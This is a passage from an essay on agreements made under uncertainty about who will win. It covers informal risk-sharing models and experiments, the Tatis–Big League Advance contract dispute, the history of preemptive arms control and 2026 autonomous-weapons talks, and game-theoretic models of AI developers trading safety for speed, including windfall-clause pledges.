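Winners can also keep an advantage in later years. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) describes the best contract that nobody will leave. The parties keep last year's balance between them unless one of them would now do better alone. That party's share then rises by just enough to make it stay. Thomas and Worrall (1988) had found the same pattern in wages, where the worker can quit for a better offer and the employer can replace the worker with someone cheaper.

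Ligon and colleagues consider two households that each earn 100 units in a good year and 50 in a bad one. Each has a 10% chance of a bad year, and both have logarithmic utility. They calculate that the households can eventually share risk fully if their discount factor, the weight they put on next year relative to this year, is above 0.965. If it is below 0.855, the households cannot share risk at all.

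In between, when only one household has a bad year, it gets some help, but less than the 25 units that would make the two equal. In later years when both earn the same, it pays some of the help back, so the other household keeps more than half of the total. The arrangement resembles a loan, except that repayment stops and any remaining balance is forgotten the next time only one household has a bad year, whichever household that is.

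Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that sufficiently patient people share risk fully in the long run, while less patient people never do. Both results depend on today's winner possibly losing later. A firm that wins a single, decisive race has no later defeat to insure against, so it needs another reason to stay in the agreement.

### How much sharing survives in practice

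Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of records from 106 households in three villages in southern India. When a household's share of village income changed, 28% of the change passed through to its share of consumption in one village, and 12% and 13% in the others. The figure would have been 0% if the households had shared all their risks and 100% if they had shared none.

The households seem to have cushioned most of their individual risk without courts or written contracts. Some of this cushioning may have come from saving rather than sharing, since recorded income was well above consumption in all three villages. The model leaves saving out. It predicted that about 13% of a change in a household's income would pass through to its consumption in each village, which is close to the actual figure for two villages but less than half of it for the third. It also predicted more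 inequality than there was.

Others have found limited commitment too simple an explanation. Bold notes in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that the standard model assumes people leave one at a time, although several could leave together and keep insuring one another. Ligon and Schechter ran games in rural Paraguay and concluded in *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish Between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions* that people were also hiding investments from their neighbours.

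Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*, studied a situation closer to that of the two firms in an experiment in 23 Zimbabwean villages. People chose a gamble with even odds of a high or a low payoff. In most villages, they could first form groups that would share all winnings equally. In some of these villages, the groups were binding. In others, members could leave after seeing their own result, either in secret or by raising a hand in front of everyone.

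| Rule for leaving the group | People who joined no group | Winners who left |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 31% | – |
| Allowed in secret | 59% | 22% (7 of 32) |
| Allowed in public | About two-thirds | 3% (1 of 34) |

Most winners paid even when they could have kept the money secretly. But they were a select group, because villagers chose whom to share with and presumably avoided anyone they distrusted. Weak enforcement had a larger effect before the gamble, when many people who would have joined a group with a binding agreement did not join one.

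Requiring people to leave in public kept winners to the agreement but did not attract members. Barr suggests that some villagers feared they would be tempted to leave and then shamed for it, and that others wanted to avoid a quarrel with a neighbour who cheated. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008) adds that punishing someone socially also hurts those who do it.

*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment at UCLA in which players had no neighbours or reputations to consider. Anonymous pairs played an unknown number of rounds, and in each round one randomly chosen player received an extra 200 units. Either player could then give the other money. When their other income was equal, a gift of 100 from the player who received the extra units would leave both with the same amount.

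Lucky players in these equal pairs gave 28 units on average when the pair had an 80% chance of continuing to the next round, and 55 when the chance was 90%. More cautious players gave more, as the theory predicts. The players could not talk to one another, so they never made an explicit promise. People who had made one might have given more. But the stakes were small, and anyone might have been the unlucky player a minute later.

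### A baseball player's future earnings

Most minor-league baseball players never earn much from the sport, while a few become very rich. Big League Advance (BLA), an investment firm, pays minor leaguers a lump sum in exchange for a percentage of their future earnings. According to Cooley (2025), the law firm that represents BLA, players who never reach the major leagues owe nothing.

In 2017 Fernando Tatis Jr., then 18, accepted $2 million from Big League Advance (BLA) in exchange for 10% of his professional earnings over 25 years if he reached the major leagues. Four years later, he signed a $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres, so he would owe BLA $34 million. He stopped paying in 2024, according to Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*.

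The price may have been reasonable when he signed. If the only possibilities were a $340 million contract and no major-league career, BLA would have broken even, before interest, at a 6% chance of success. A player with those odds, $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility would have valued his prospects at about $163,000 without the sale and $2.8 million with it. (These odds are only an illustration, and Tatis says that BLA rushed him into the deal when he knew little about finance.)

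Once he was a star, however, he had nothing more to gain from BLA, which had paid him everything at the start. His only financial reason to pay was his legal obligation.

BLA began arbitration in September 2024. In June 2025, Tatis sued, arguing that BLA was an unlicensed lender and that California law made the contract void. BLA describes the payment as an investment, not a loan. Bell (2025), in *San Diego Padres Right Fielder Loses Breach of Contract Arbitration*, reports that the court refused to halt the arbitration and that the arbitrator ruled for BLA on 11 September 2025. The arbitrator ordered Tatis to pay about $3.74 million, including $3.23 million in missed payments, with the rest covering interest, legal fees and costs.

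In May 2026, Judge Judy Bae of the San Diego Superior Court upheld the award because Tatis had not challenged the contract's legality before arbitration began. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that his lawsuit had been dismissed. The judge agreed with Tatis that California law applied but did not decide whether the contract was lawful, according to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026). His lawyer said he would probably appeal.

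The contract has held so far, but the penalty for challenging it was small. Beyond the money he already owed, the award cost Tatis about $505,000, not counting his own lawyers' fees. If he still had $25 million to pay over the rest of his career, a 2% chance of escaping the contract would have been worth $500,000.

Minor-league players have also formed income pools, in which each promises the others a share of any large future earnings. Suppose ten players each promise 10% to a common fund, and one goes on to earn $50 million. He owes the fund $5 million, and each of the ten, including him, receives $500,000 from it. Unlike Tatis, he never received a lump sum, and his partners would each have to go to court over $500,000, whereas BLA had $34 million at stake. But he might find it harder to cheat old teammates than an investment firm, just as the Zimbabwean villagers seem to have found it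 harder to cheat their neighbours.

### Remedies and their limits

**Escrow and collateral.** Before the race, each firm could deposit money with an outsider and agree to lose the deposit if it wins but doesn't pay. With a deposit of 300 units, the winner in the earlier example would pay up to 580 units instead of 280. Securing the full 5,000 would take a deposit of 4,720 units from each firm, which neither is likely to have before it wins. Ligon and colleagues discuss similar bonds between villagers, but point out that wealth can also weaken an agreement, because people with savings can manage without their neighbours.

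The firms could secure the agreement by exchanging half their shares while the race is even, so that the winner would not have to make a payment later. But the winner's managers might move the valuable business into a new company in which the rival has no shares. States have no shares to exchange, so they could not use this method.

**Staged performance.** Splitting one payment of 5,000 units into fifty of 100 helps only if the loser supplies something in return each time. Each payment is well below the 280 that leaving would cost the winner, but a winner that skips the first escapes the other 49 as well. If the loser delivers parts worth 120 units to the winner for every payment of 100, the winner will want to continue. The loser must then pay to make the parts, so the arrangement is closer to ordinary trade than to insurance.

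A one-year contract limits how much circumstances can change before the firms review it. But if the race lasts longer, they will have to renew the contract when they know who is ahead, and the leader may refuse the old terms. A clause that lets the winner renegotiate can save part of a deal that would otherwise collapse, as when the lucky household in the village model keeps a larger share. It also gives a winner that would have paid in full a reason to threaten to leave.

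**Third-party enforcement.** Binding rules attracted more people to the Zimbabwean groups, and a court can likewise make firms more willing to sign, but enforcement can be slow. BLA waited 20 months from the start of arbitration for a ruling, which Tatis may still appeal. The enforcer must also remain stronger than the winner, which becomes doubtful if the prize is large enough to change who holds power. States seldom accept a court that could force them to comply.

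A firm that needs lenders, suppliers and future partners may honor an early agreement at a loss to protect its reputation for keeping its word. That reputation is worth most to a firm that expects to keep needing others, and a bigger prize may leave the winner needing them less. Some of them may also prefer doing business with a rich firm that broke its promise to standing by the loser.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

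Even a winner that intends to honor an early agreement may not know what it owes. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cullen O'Keefe considers agreements that people sign before advanced AI exists and must carry out afterwards. He distinguishes three difficulties: the parties may know every possible outcome but not which will occur, they may be unable to list the outcomes, or the resulting world may be so unfamiliar that the agreement's terms no longer make sense in it.

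The law copes best with outcomes the parties can foresee, because a contract can set out what each party owes in each case. Two competing firms, for example, can agree that the loser will get half the prize. But suppose the winner makes no profit, either because its government takes over the technology or because the firm gives the technology away and gains enormous influence instead of money. A contract that divides profits would then give the loser nothing. O'Keefe's everyday example is a business that rents a neon sign for years and then finds that wartime rules forbid lighting it at night.

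His solution is to leave some decisions until more is known, while agreeing beforehand on who will make them and by what standard. He discusses five legal tools:

- An option lets one party decide later whether to accept an offer that the other cannot withdraw. The loser could hold a right to buy part of whatever the winner produces.
- A broad standard, such as a duty to share benefits reasonably, can cover cases that a precise formula would miss.
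- Impossibility doctrines release the parties when circumstances change drastically.
- A renegotiation clause releases them from particular duties and has them work out new ones.
- An arbitrator or other third party can settle disputes with binding force.

Each of these gives the winner something to dispute once it knows its position, such as what "reasonably" means. Impossibility doctrines are a particular problem for a contract meant to insure against upheaval, because a winner could cite the upheaval itself as grounds for release. The firms could exclude that defence in advance, but they would then be bound even if the terms became absurd.

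O'Keefe accepts that a powerful party could exploit flexible terms, and that this danger will sometimes make rigid ones better. Flexibility is most worthwhile when the agreement rests on an assumption that probably won't last and the parties have a trustworthy way to settle the details later. He doesn't examine how contracts held up in earlier upheavals, and lawyers developed these tools for much smaller changes than the ones he has in mind.

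## Weapons banned before they were fielded

States sometimes agree to limit a weapon before any of them has fielded it, a practice called preemptive arms control. If agreement is easier before states know their positions, they should sign such limits while no state leads in the technology and refuse them once one does. Eight cases between 1899 and 1995 give this idea only partial support. In three of the five bans that held, the United States led in the relevant technology and agreed anyway.

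### Antarctica, space and the seabed

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. It also freezes the territorial claims, so nobody had to give one up. Each party avoided the expense of defending territory there against the others, in a contest whose winner nobody could predict.

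The signatories did not know what Antarctica might be worth. The treaty gives them some protection if they guessed wrong, because any voting member may call a conference to review it after it has been in force for 30 years. That period ended in 1991, but nobody has called a conference, and the military ban has held. The parties had more trouble agreeing on minerals. They spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining, then dropped them and banned mining in 1991.

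The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space, and from claiming the Moon as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union were then racing to land there, and neither could be sure of winning. Of the eight cases, this one comes closest to a bargain between evenly matched rivals.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little when they agreed in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. A missile fired from the ground could reach its target in about half an hour, whereas a bomb in low orbit passes over any given target only now and then and is harder to maintain. The treaty does not ban ground-launched missiles, although they travel through space. The Soviet Union built a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit, and the US government decided that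 this did not break the treaty.

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But in 2024, US officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Russia then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present. It finds that states have kept weapons out of new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, only when the rule was clear and the weapons would have had little military value there.

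The Seabed Treaty of 1971 also banned weapons before anyone had fielded them. The Soviet Union first proposed to ban all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, because it already had lines of underwater microphones there to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and only beyond 12 miles from the coast. Neither side had much reason to fix missiles to the sea floor when submarines could carry them. The ban has held, but it does not cover the microphones, the one system that a party had fielded and wanted to keep.

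*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) offers another explanation for Cold War arms control: the superpowers used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On this view, uncertainty about which superpower would gain may have mattered less than their shared lead over everyone else.

### Weather and lasers

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes to lengthen the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. No other country was known to have used the weather in this way. The press exposed the programme, and in 1974 officials told the Senate that its results were limited and hard to verify. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty banning hostile modification of the environment. The treaty opened for signature in 1977.

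The ban on weather control as a weapon came after its first use, so it was preemptive only for more powerful methods that nobody had yet developed. The country that was ahead agreed to the ban after finding that its own method did not work very well. This experience made agreement easier because it showed how useful the weapon was without giving either side an advantage. The treaty covers only changes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", which leaves room for minor cloud-seeding. Nobody has shown that a party has broken it, but weather control has not become an effective weapon either.

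Lasers that blind soldiers were more likely to reach the battlefield. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, when many governments still thought of such weapons as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991 to make the case. Early in 1995, sellers advertised two kinds of laser that could be used against people, which helped persuade governments that the problem was real. They adopted the ban that October, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

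Delay helped the ban on blinding lasers, because the campaign had more success once the weapon was close enough to being fielded to frighten people. By then, however, it was also clearer who could build it. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, cites a report that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development. The United States had opposed a ban, but it cancelled its research on blinding lasers and became a leading supporter.

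It also secured wording that bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable enemy sensors or dazzle people temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think allowing dazzling helps explain why the ban has worked so well, since a dazzled soldier is also out of action for a while. The Army's ten systems seem to have been meant mainly for use against sensors, so the leader gave up little it needed.

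### Balloons, the bomb and multiple warheads

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons were too inaccurate to be much use, but the American delegate William Crozier argued against a permanent ban because better aircraft might one day shorten wars.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, states had a better idea of their positions. France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the first version but now supported renewal because aircraft threatened the advantage its navy gave it. The conference renewed the ban, but Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and all the main powers bombed enemy cities during the First World War.

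The states that expected to gain from aircraft abandoned the ban, and the one that expected to lose came to support it, as one would expect if agreement depends on not knowing who will gain. But aircraft had also become much more useful by 1907, which would have weakened support for the ban even if every country had been equally good at building them.

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work, send inspectors everywhere and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

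Both plans required one side to trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its laboratories and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check that nobody else was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

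In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to start such talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and they refused. An offer then might have met less suspicion, but the two sides would still have been unevenly placed, because the United States was already far ahead.

In the talks that led to the SALT I accords of 1972, negotiators discussed multiple-warhead missiles, whose warheads can hit separate targets. The United States first tested these missiles in 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970, while the Soviet Union did not test any until 1973.

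In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had long refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up on the technology. Neither offer succeeded, and the accords did not limit the number of warheads per missile. They did freeze the number of missile launchers, of which the Soviet Union had more.

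The American lead soon shrank. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had helped direct the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. The United States had known that it was ahead in 1970 but had given too little weight to what would happen when the Soviet Union caught up.

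Governments still reached some agreements after their positions were known. The same accords included a treaty limiting missile defences, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses to show how a government can seek disarmament, stability and an advantage over its rival at once.

| Weapon or place | Who was ahead | Military value at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Nobody clearly | Low, but rising by 1907 | Ban failed as aircraft improved |
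| Atomic bombs, 1946 | United States | Very high | No agreement |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | Nobody clearly | Low | Ban has held |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 1967 | Nobody clearly | Low | Ban has held so far |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | United States | Low | Ban has held |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1972 | United States | High | Left out of the accords |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | United States | Low | Ban has held |
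| Blinding lasers, 1995 | United States | Low, given the alternatives | Ban has held |

Military value explains which bans held better than uncertainty about who was ahead does. Every ban that held was on a weapon with little military value, regardless of who was ahead.

### Weapons worth racing for

A simple calculation shows why value matters so much. Suppose two states can each spend 10 units to race for a weapon. The winner gains 30 units of advantage and the loser loses 30. If the odds are even, each expects to lose 10 by racing, so both prefer a ban. A state with an 80% chance of winning expects a gain of 18 from the contest, or 8 after its costs, and will refuse. With costs of c and an advantage of v, a state that does not mind risk will accept a ban as long as its chance of winning is below

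1/2 + c / (2v).

Here the limit is 67%. If the advantage is worth only 5 units, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so even a state certain of winning would sign. But a ban would change nothing in that case, because neither state would spend 10 units racing for a weapon to gain 5.

Uncertainty about who will win therefore matters only when the weapon is worth racing for, and the successful bans provide little evidence about such weapons. The two clearest high-value cases, atomic bombs and multiple warheads, came up for negotiation when the United States was already ahead. In none of the eight cases did both sides agree, while the race was still open, to ban a weapon they expected to be decisive. The failures are consistent with the idea that states that are ahead refuse to give up their advantage, but they can't show that the same states would have agreed to a ban before either had a lead.

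The record is also biased because unwanted weapons are the easiest to ban. Watts finds that states have been somewhat more willing to accept limits on weapons they have not deployed, but he calls the link tenuous. States rarely develop weapons that clearly violate the laws of war, so a weapon may be undeployed because nobody wanted it. Lists of treaties also omit proposals that governments never seriously considered.

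Watts considers effectiveness the most important of six traits that affect whether states will regulate a weapon. The others are how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how much it threatens the existing order and how bad its reputation is. Powers that were ahead under the old order have often tried to ban weapons that might overturn it. Medieval church leaders banned the crossbow, which let foot soldiers kill mounted nobles, and Britain tried repeatedly to ban submarines. Few such attempts have worked. Both the states most eager for a ban and their rivals knew that the weapon would put those states at a disadvantage.

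A state that expects to lose from a ban may still accept it to protect its reputation. In 1899, other delegations at The Hague supported a ban on expanding bullets, partly because it would mainly affect Britain, which made the bullets for its colonial wars. Britain objected but had accepted the ban by 1907. Such pressure would probably be weaker if the weapon could decide a major war.

### Interests built around a weapon

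Once an army has fielded a weapon, soldiers train with it, factories make it and officials defend its budget. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that preemptive bans can be easier because states do not yet rely on the weapon and it has fewer defenders inside the government. For example, the seabed treaty was much narrower because the United States already had working microphones on the seabed.

Fielded weapons can be banned, but slowly. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions grew out of efforts in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but states did not agree to ban anti-personnel mines until 1997 or cluster munitions until 2008. They did so without the United States, Russia or China, which had invested heavily in these weapons. The ban on blinding lasers took only nine years from the Swedish and Swiss proposal. But blinding lasers also had close substitutes, so it is unclear from this comparison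 how much of the difference came from acting before deployment.

It is harder to prove that a weapon is cruel before anyone has used it. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because nobody had shown that they were inhumane. Supporters of the laser ban dealt with this problem by comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

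Early rules can also miss the form that a weapon takes. The 1899 gas ban applied only to shells, so it did not cover the gas that Germany released from canisters in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth think that preemptive bans work better when they describe a weapon's purpose, such as causing permanent blindness, than when they rely on technical details that may change.

Failed rules may still make later agreements easier. The bombing rules of 1899 and 1907 did not protect cities in either world war, but lawyers drew on them when states accepted stricter rules in 1977. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets became a precedent for the later ban on expanding bullets. People who judge early agreements only by whether they worked at once will miss this benefit.

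### Checking that others comply

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, the deal fails.

Suppose a state has signed a ban and is tempted to build the weapon in secret. Each year of trying lowers its payoff by 2 units and has a 10% chance of success. Compared with the deal collapsing while the state has no weapon, success is worth 100 units more to the state, and keeping the deal is worth 20 more. The deal ends if the state succeeds, because everyone will then know, or if its rival catches it first.

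Ignoring the delay before these rewards arrive, an attempt brings an average benefit of 8 units. If the rival has a probability t of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the average loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9t) units. The state will therefore keep the ban only if t is at least one third. It must let inspectors in only if satellites and spies can't achieve that probability, and the ban will then fail if the inspectors would learn too much about its bases.

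If a weapon is worth only 40 units, the required probability falls to zero. Low value and easy verification are therefore partly the same explanation, because states do not need to watch closely for violations that would bring little reward. This may be why some of the successful bans have weak checks. Parties to the seabed and environmental treaties can complain to the UN Security Council, and the convention that contains the laser ban has no formal verification system.

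Antarctica has the opposite arrangement, with inspectors from the treaty's voting members free to visit any station at any time. This openness carries little risk, since research stations usually have few military secrets. It was riskier for Iraq after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections even after suspending his weapons programmes because he feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him.

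Monitoring may also explain part of the failure to ban multiple warheads. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. Monitoring is not the whole explanation, because radar and other sensors could observe flight tests from a distance. A ban on testing would have been easier to check than a ban on production, but it would also have preserved the American lead.

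Coe and Vaynman's argument challenges the idea that knowing who is ahead prevents agreement. A state that wants to stay ahead should welcome a deal that preserves its lead and saves money. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, allowed Britain and the United States more large warships than Japan. Everyone knew who was ahead, yet the treaty limited construction until Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

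An outright ban cannot reflect a lead in this way, because it leaves both sides with none of the weapon, so the leader would have to receive something else in return. Preemptive bans should therefore depend more than numerical limits do on uncertainty about positions. However, the successful ones mostly avoided this problem by covering weapons that the leader did not want.

Scharre and Lamberth find that bans hold largely because states fear retaliation, and that a ban's legal status matters little. Germany used poison gas during the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate in kind. A state deciding whether to break a ban weighs what it would gain against what it would lose, as a winning firm does when deciding whether to break a promise. The threat of retaliation is therefore a weak protection against a weapon so powerful that its first owner need not fear a response.

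### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Parties to the CCW, the convention that contains the laser ban, have discussed them since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others had prevented any move towards binding rules at that year's review conference.

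The talks made some progress in 2026. An expert group agreed on elements of a future instrument and then adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The group left open what kind of instrument it would be. Le Poidevin (2026) described the remaining resistance in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

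In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol on AI weapons by 2028, while a group of seven countries wanted one in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject later that month. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, a campaign group counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

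The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The 128 parties instead agreed to work by consensus on an instrument that may have no legal force. Ziegler (2026) describes the result as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

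Some of the strongest military powers are among the opponents, as one would expect if states that hope to lead refuse a ban. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says the states ready to negotiate include some with a declared military interest in these weapons.

Uncertainty has not persuaded opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons either. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) predicted that states were unlikely to accept a meaningful ban soon, mainly because they did not know how effective the weapons would be. A state can be unsure who will win an arms race and still want to keep a weapon that might prove very useful. The delegates at The Hague had a similar doubt about balloons, so they limited that ban to five years, which made it easier to accept but also to abandon.

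A ban on all autonomous weapons would no longer be preemptive. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries are already developing and using weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for radar transmitters and dives into them, dates from the 1990s. A narrower ban might still be adopted before armies depend on the weapons it forbids. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

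Even a narrow ban would be hard to check. Autonomy is mostly software, and a drone may look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets. Inspectors might have to examine the code, which could also show them how to defeat the weapon. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because they caused a distinctive injury and armies had other ways to get a similar effect. The new mandate also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block the next stage while more armies field weapons they would have to give up under a treaty.

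## How knowing who is ahead changes a race between AI developers

None of the eight arms control cases shows what happens when evenly matched rivals negotiate over a technology they expect to be decisive. Researchers have studied that situation for advanced AI mainly by modeling it. In most of these models, developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions, so news about who is ahead affects both how dangerous the race is and whether the rivals can make a deal.

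### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, a disaster ruins everyone.

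A firm's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the firm minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the firm does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, and each has an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.6. The rival can beat that with a safety just under 0.4, for a utility of almost 0.4, whereas letting the leader win is worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3. The rival therefore overtakes. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, its score is 0.8. The rival would now have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. In general,

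winner's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1,

where the lead is the gap between the two capabilities. In this example, a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would allow the leader to be completely safe, and a known tie would make disaster certain.

### What the firms know

Armstrong and colleagues draw each firm's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare firms that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with firms that know only their own and firms that know everyone's.

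Take two firms with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. If neither knows anything, a firm that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.0025. The cut costs it 0.005, because it had an even chance of winning anyway and would now win less safely. Both firms therefore stay completely safe. A firm that knows only its own capability sets its safety at two-thirds of that figure, up to 1, so weak firms take risks and strong ones do not. If both capabilities are public, the firms follow the rule about leads. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two firms:

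| Enmity | Maximum capability | Firms know nothing | Firms know their own capability | Firms know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when firms know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other parameters. When firms know only their own capabilities, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, so both firms must be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong firms also take risks if they are close in capability. With a maximum capability of 2, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if enmity is below about 0.29.

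Learning who is ahead makes the firms behave more dangerously, even if they never had a deal to lose. This differs from the Hirshleifer effect, in which news destroys a chance to share risk. The harm is greater with more competitors. With five firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is 20% if the firms know nothing and 45% if everything is public.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were more or less ignorant of their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That description fits less well now that developers release models that their rivals can test.

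### A pledge signed before capabilities are known

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to this race a windfall clause, an agreement in which firms commit to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs. A firm's donation enmity measures how much it minds the prize going to good causes, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning the prize) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

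A pledge makes the race safer by reducing how much a firm gains from winning. If the firms pledge the whole prize, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither firm has a reason to cut corners on safety.

With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, average safety without a clause is about 0.77. Each firm has an even chance of winning, and a safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, an average of 0.75. The race is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.77, or about 0.58, to each firm before it learns its capability. A full pledge guarantees safety and is worth 1 minus the donation enmity, so both firms will sign if their donation enmity is at most about 0.42.

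Pledging half the prize can leave firms worse off than having no pledge at all. At a donation enmity of 0.4, pledging the whole prize is worth 0.600 to each firm, pledging half is worth 0.575, and having no clause is worth 0.578. Firms that pledge half give up a good deal but still have a reason to race.

These figures assume that the firms sign in ignorance but learn everyone's capabilities before they choose their safety levels. If they also chose their safety levels in ignorance, the race would be safe even without a pledge and worth 0.75 to each firm, and they would accept a full pledge only at a donation enmity of 0.25 or less. Much of the appeal of signing early therefore comes from the firms expecting to learn who is ahead before they race.

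### A pledge signed once the leader is known

Bova and colleagues also let the firms sign late, when they know each other's capabilities. They report that late clauses are often easier to agree on than early ones. This is surprising given how the firm with a 99% chance of winning responded when a mediator offered it an equal split. Unlike that firm, a narrow leader in this race is itself in danger. With a lead of 0.2, it has a 60% chance of winning a race that ends in disaster.

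Suppose both firms have a donation enmity of 0.3. Without a clause, the leader's utility is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. A pledge of 68% of the prize shrinks the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, which equals the lead, so the leader can be completely safe and still win. The leader's utility rises to 0.80 and the rival's to 0.64.

A suitable late clause exists whenever the donation enmity is at most 1 / (1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. With a lead of 0.2, this limit is 0.71, compared with the early limit of 0.42. The late clause also costs less, because the firms can choose the smallest pledge that makes this race safe. In the next table, the donation enmity stays at 0.3 and the lead varies.

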